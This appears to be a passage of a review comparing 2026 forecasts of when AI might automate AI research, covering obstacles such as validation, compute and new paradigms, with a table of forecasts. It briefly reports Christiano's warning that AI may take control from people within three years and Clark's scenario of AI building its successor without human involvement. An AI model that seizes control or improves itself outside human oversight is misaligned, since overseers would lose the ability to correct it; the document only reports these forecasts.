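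None of the planned questions were about when an obstacle would disappear, but some participants gave dates anyway. The company scientist assumed that time horizons would double every four months and guessed that 40-hour tasks were five doublings away, which would mean spring 2027. The Stanford student expected AI to find ways to pre-train models much more efficiently within one or two years. The student expected milestones in drug discovery to come later, because laboratory tests of a drug take months or years.

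The study's sample wasn't random. A single researcher identified the themes, and Claude classified the participants' positions for some comparisons between groups. The study is more useful as a catalogue of obstacles than as a measure of how many researchers believe in each. It also predates nearly all the evidence from 2026.

### When could AI do the research alone?

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make the boldest of the dated forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. They predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. The AI Futures Project, where they work, had moved its dates only slightly earlier in its second-quarter update. Eli Lifland's own median had been about 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

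Most of their methods extend a recent trend:

- One extends AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing ideas and experiments, in a straight line. It gives July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty about the inputs.
- Another extends Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does at each level of autonomy, and gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Employees may exaggerate, but the team thinks the exponential curve it used could be too cautious.
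- A fourth method asks how much extra help each further point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings. It gives July or December 2027.
- A toy model by Tom Davidson predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only on the assumption that a software-only explosion happens.

The first four methods depend heavily on what Anthropic has measured or its staff have reported, so they are less independent than they look. If Anthropic's progress was unusual, or its staff misjudged it, several of the dates would be wrong at once.

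The team also has a more detailed model, which includes the way automation speeds up further automation. METR's figures surprised the team, which takes them to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. The researchers kept the model anyway and looked only at the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. The date is later if the histories must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, because in most of those that reached 1.7 by November, the speed-up had been growing faster than that. This forecast is hard to trust because it comes from a few unlikely simulations, and the team suspects the model itself was wrong but hasn't been able to establish why.

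We can learn less about validation from the forecast than it seems, because the milestone compares AI only with people working *without* AI. A company might do even better with both, and keep people to judge the results. However, research taste includes much of what validation requires, and the straight-line method assumes that AI's taste will keep improving at its recent rate. In the detailed model's median case, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested don't fit that description well, though they ran on an earlier AI model.

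The forecast implies that existing kinds of chips are enough at least to automate AI research, because 2027 is too soon for a new kind to be running in large numbers.

The team also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. That would require good judgement in law, medicine and management as well as in machine learning. Mowshowitz thinks even the superhuman AI researcher is slightly less than 50% likely in 2027. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

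OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. A company may choose a target date to motivate its staff or impress investors, so a target isn't the same as a forecast.

In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gave an over 60% chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. He also gave a 30% chance by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Three weeks later, in *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) wrote that such a system, which he compared to a 3D printer that prints its own, finer print head, could come within two years.

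Clark's milestone is the closest of these to autonomous validation, because a system that builds its successor alone has to determine whether the successor is better. But his argument relies mainly on benchmark trends, which are weak evidence about AI's ability to judge work that has no score.

Chan and colleagues say some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will automate AI research projects lasting several months. They thought productivity gains so far were below the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it. Their forecast is about the length of projects more than the quality of the judgement in them. It isn't fully independent of the other forecasts, because Chan's co-authors include Clark, Davidson and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

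### Christiano and the example of mathematics

Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member who helped invent a training method behind ChatGPT, thought in September that sustained acceleration was about 50% likely. By 10 November he put it at around two-thirds, though he had low confidence in the data, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes him as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow.

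METR's report was one reason, and AI's performance on research tasks in computer science and mathematics was another. Christiano thinks mathematics advanced more in October than in the previous decade, and he asks what would happen if machine learning advanced as quickly. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he accepts that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more money and attention.

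Mathematicians can validate results with proof checkers, but machine learning researchers have only experiments and benchmarks. If proof checkers were the main reason for October's results, those results are weak evidence of how soon AI could do the same in a field without such checkers. Christiano also cites a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people around ten hours. AI did under 2% of them acceptably a year ago and does about 40% now. Those jobs are closer to ordinary work, though a client can still say what counts as an acceptable result.

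Much of the attention went to Christiano's warning of a "high risk" that AI will take control from people within three years. That warning forecasts a possible consequence of an intelligence explosion, which also depends on the AI systems' goals and on what governments do. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says such numbers are subjective opinions and don't come from a quantitative model.

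### Two clues about validation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closer than most to giving a probability for the validation obstacle. In a 2026 interview, he gave a 90% chance that a "country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years, according to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. One of his remaining doubts is that AI may only master tasks whose results can be verified. He expects AI to generalise from tasks it can check to tasks it can't, but if it doesn't, he thinks it will still master every task that can be verified.

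That is the difference between a narrow intelligence explosion and a general one. The 10% covers every way he could be wrong, so he must give validation at most a 10% chance of blocking such AI until 2036. His forecast allows for people still checking results by then, as long as the checking doesn't block such AI.

The other clue comes from comparing AI's performance on tasks that are easier or harder to check. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is around 20 times as long on certain software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify as on METR's tasks, and that a factor well above 100 is plausible. The author had expected a factor of about four.

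If time horizons double every four months on both kinds of task, a factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, so AI would reach a given length on METR's tasks about 17 months after reaching it on the easily verified ones. For a factor of 100, the delay would be about 27 months. This assumes that the two trends stay parallel, which nobody has shown. The delay would presumably be longer for work without clear criteria for success. This kind of calculation couldn't give a date for a field where AI made no progress until it had a good evaluator.

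### Chips, memory and power

Forecasts about hardware are mostly about the timing of shortages and deliveries. For example, gas-turbine orders stretch into 2029, and Nesov expects most of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra racks to be installed that year. These dates concern how fast companies can build more of what they already know how to make.

Forecasts put the start of a wider slowdown earlier. Dettmers predicted in 2025 that scaling would last one or two more years. Toby Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, expects a worldwide compute bottleneck in about 2028. He gives this as one reason AI might arrive later than he expects, because improvements in algorithms may have depended more on growth in computing power than he thought.

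Training data may run short at about the same time. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers would then depend more on model-generated data, which works best in fields where it can be checked for correctness.

Christiano disagrees about when a slowdown will come. He says the present pace can't last indefinitely, but he sees no real evidence that it will end in the next four years. METR found that no significant shortage would prevent progress at Anthropic for 12 months, but this doesn't settle the disagreement because that period ends before the shortage Alexander expects begins.

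These dates overlap with the forecasts for automated research. If AI took over AI research in 2027 and the supply of chips tightened in 2028, companies would have a huge number of artificial researchers just as their computing power began growing more slowly. That would come close to testing whether software alone can produce an intelligence explosion. Alexander says nobody knows how research would progress with far more talent than compute, and that self-improvement could "fizzle out completely" or "go vertical".

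None of these forecasts includes a date for a new kind of chip or material replacing the GPU. The closest thing to a deadline is the point when silicon chips reach their physical limits. At the recent rate of improvement, they would reach the limits estimated by Ho and colleagues between about 2034 and 2043, long after the dates most of these forecasters give for automating AI research.

### A new form of knowledge

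Yann LeCun, the best-known advocate of a new representation, gave no definite date for his company's first world model, according to The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. In June 2026 he said that going beyond current systems would require new paradigms, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). His company, AMI Labs, had raised $1.03 billion to build world models.

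LeCun has been clearer about what won't happen soon. In February he said human-level AI was still years away, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. In June he borrowed Amodei's phrase to say there wouldn't be a country of geniuses in a data centre "next year". His view conflicts directly with the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. But he was speaking before METR's report and GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3. He also said that building better language models could be one path to human-level AI, though "kind of a slow way". If that path is only slow, a new paradigm would bring human-level AI sooner but wouldn't be strictly necessary.

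The lack of dates is reasonable. Genewein and colleagues think paradigm changes are nearly impossible to forecast, and the Stanford student in the interviews said that nobody can tell in advance which ideas will turn out to be paradigm changes. Forecasters can extend trends in the length of tasks AI can complete or the price of computing power because both have changed fairly steadily, but they have no trend to extend for an idea that nobody has had yet.

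### The forecasts side by side

The Forecasting Research Institute published the slowest of the dated forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It surveyed experts and "superforecasters", who have strong forecasting records, in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that they do, the median forecast for the year they will agree was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' medians together suggest roughly a 40% chance by 2050, although combining medians is only approximate.

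The obstacles in the last column are inferences unless the table says otherwise.

| Who | When made | Milestone | Forecast | Obstacle implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Validation in AI research |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Validation in most fields |
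| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | Validation in AI research |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | Validation in AI research |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that could build its successor alone | 30% by 2027, over 60% by the end of 2028 | Validation in AI research |
| Chan and colleagues | 2026 | AI research projects of several months | Mid-2028 | Carrying out long projects |
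| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year, without a slowdown | Validation and compute |
| Dario Amodei | 2026 | "Country of geniuses" | 90% within ten years | Validation (stated) |
| Scott Alexander | Undated | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | Compute, and learning on the job (both stated) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI better than most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | None in particular |
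| Dettmers | 2025 | End of useful scaling | Within one or two years | Hardware (stated) |
| Scott Alexander | Undated | Worldwide compute bottleneck | About 2028 | Supply of chips (stated) |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | Appreciable slowing of progress | From 2027 | Compute |
| Yann LeCun | 2026 | Human-level AI from a new paradigm | | Representation (stated) |

### Why are the dates so far apart?

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different milestones. A company could automate AI research years before AI could do every office job, and Alexander distinguishes both from when AI would actually do the work. He gives a 50% chance that at least ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them.

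But definitions can't explain the largest gap in the table. The AI Futures Project's second milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything, while the Forecasting Research Institute asks about AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in each occupation. The project's standard is at least as demanding, yet its date is about two decades earlier. The institute's question includes the time experts would take to agree that the standard had been met, but that probably wouldn't take twenty years.

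The forecasters also had different evidence. The institute's panel answered six months before METR's report, which led Lifland to bring his median forward by about three years. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But OpenAI's own research, published in November, found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one, Mother Jones reports. OpenAI published more data than Anthropic had allowed METR to release. The same article calls the most alarming forecasts outliers even among people who worry about AI taking over.

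Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that the gap between benchmarks and real work inside AI companies is large and growing every month, but Redwood's author, who looked at similar tasks earlier, puts it at a factor of two or three and thinks it isn't growing fast. Naam compares results on real tasks with what benchmark trends predict for the newest models, which makes his gap larger. If the gap is growing as he says, every method that extends a benchmark trend will give dates that are too early.

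The assumption that matters most for distant milestones is how strongly progress feeds back on itself. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace and the pace doubles every year. After *t* years, AI will have made

2(2^*t* − 1)/ln 2

years of progress at the old pace.

| Distance at the old pace | Time at a constant doubled pace | Time if the pace also doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 years | 15 months |
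| 20 years | 10 years | 3 years |

The feedback brings the nearer milestone forward by only nine months, which helps to explain why the AI Futures Project's simple extrapolations still give dates in 2027 and 2028 even though they leave out any further speed-up from automation. The feedback brings the more distant milestone forward by seven years, so two people could agree about today's AI, and even about when it will automate AI research, but disagree by many years about when it will surpass people at everything.

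In *Ryan Greenblatt*, Ryan Greenblatt and Dwarkesh Patel debated whether AI would, within about a year of reaching human level, multiply into tens of billions of systems far better than human experts in every field. Patel had long doubted it, because he expected shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to slow the process. Greenblatt argued that human-level AI might build runaway superintelligence by 2032.

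Finally, several of the earliest dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland and colleagues want developers to slow down, and so does Christiano. If developers do slow down, and AI research still depends on people in 2029, the delay won't show that validation, hardware or representation was the obstacle.
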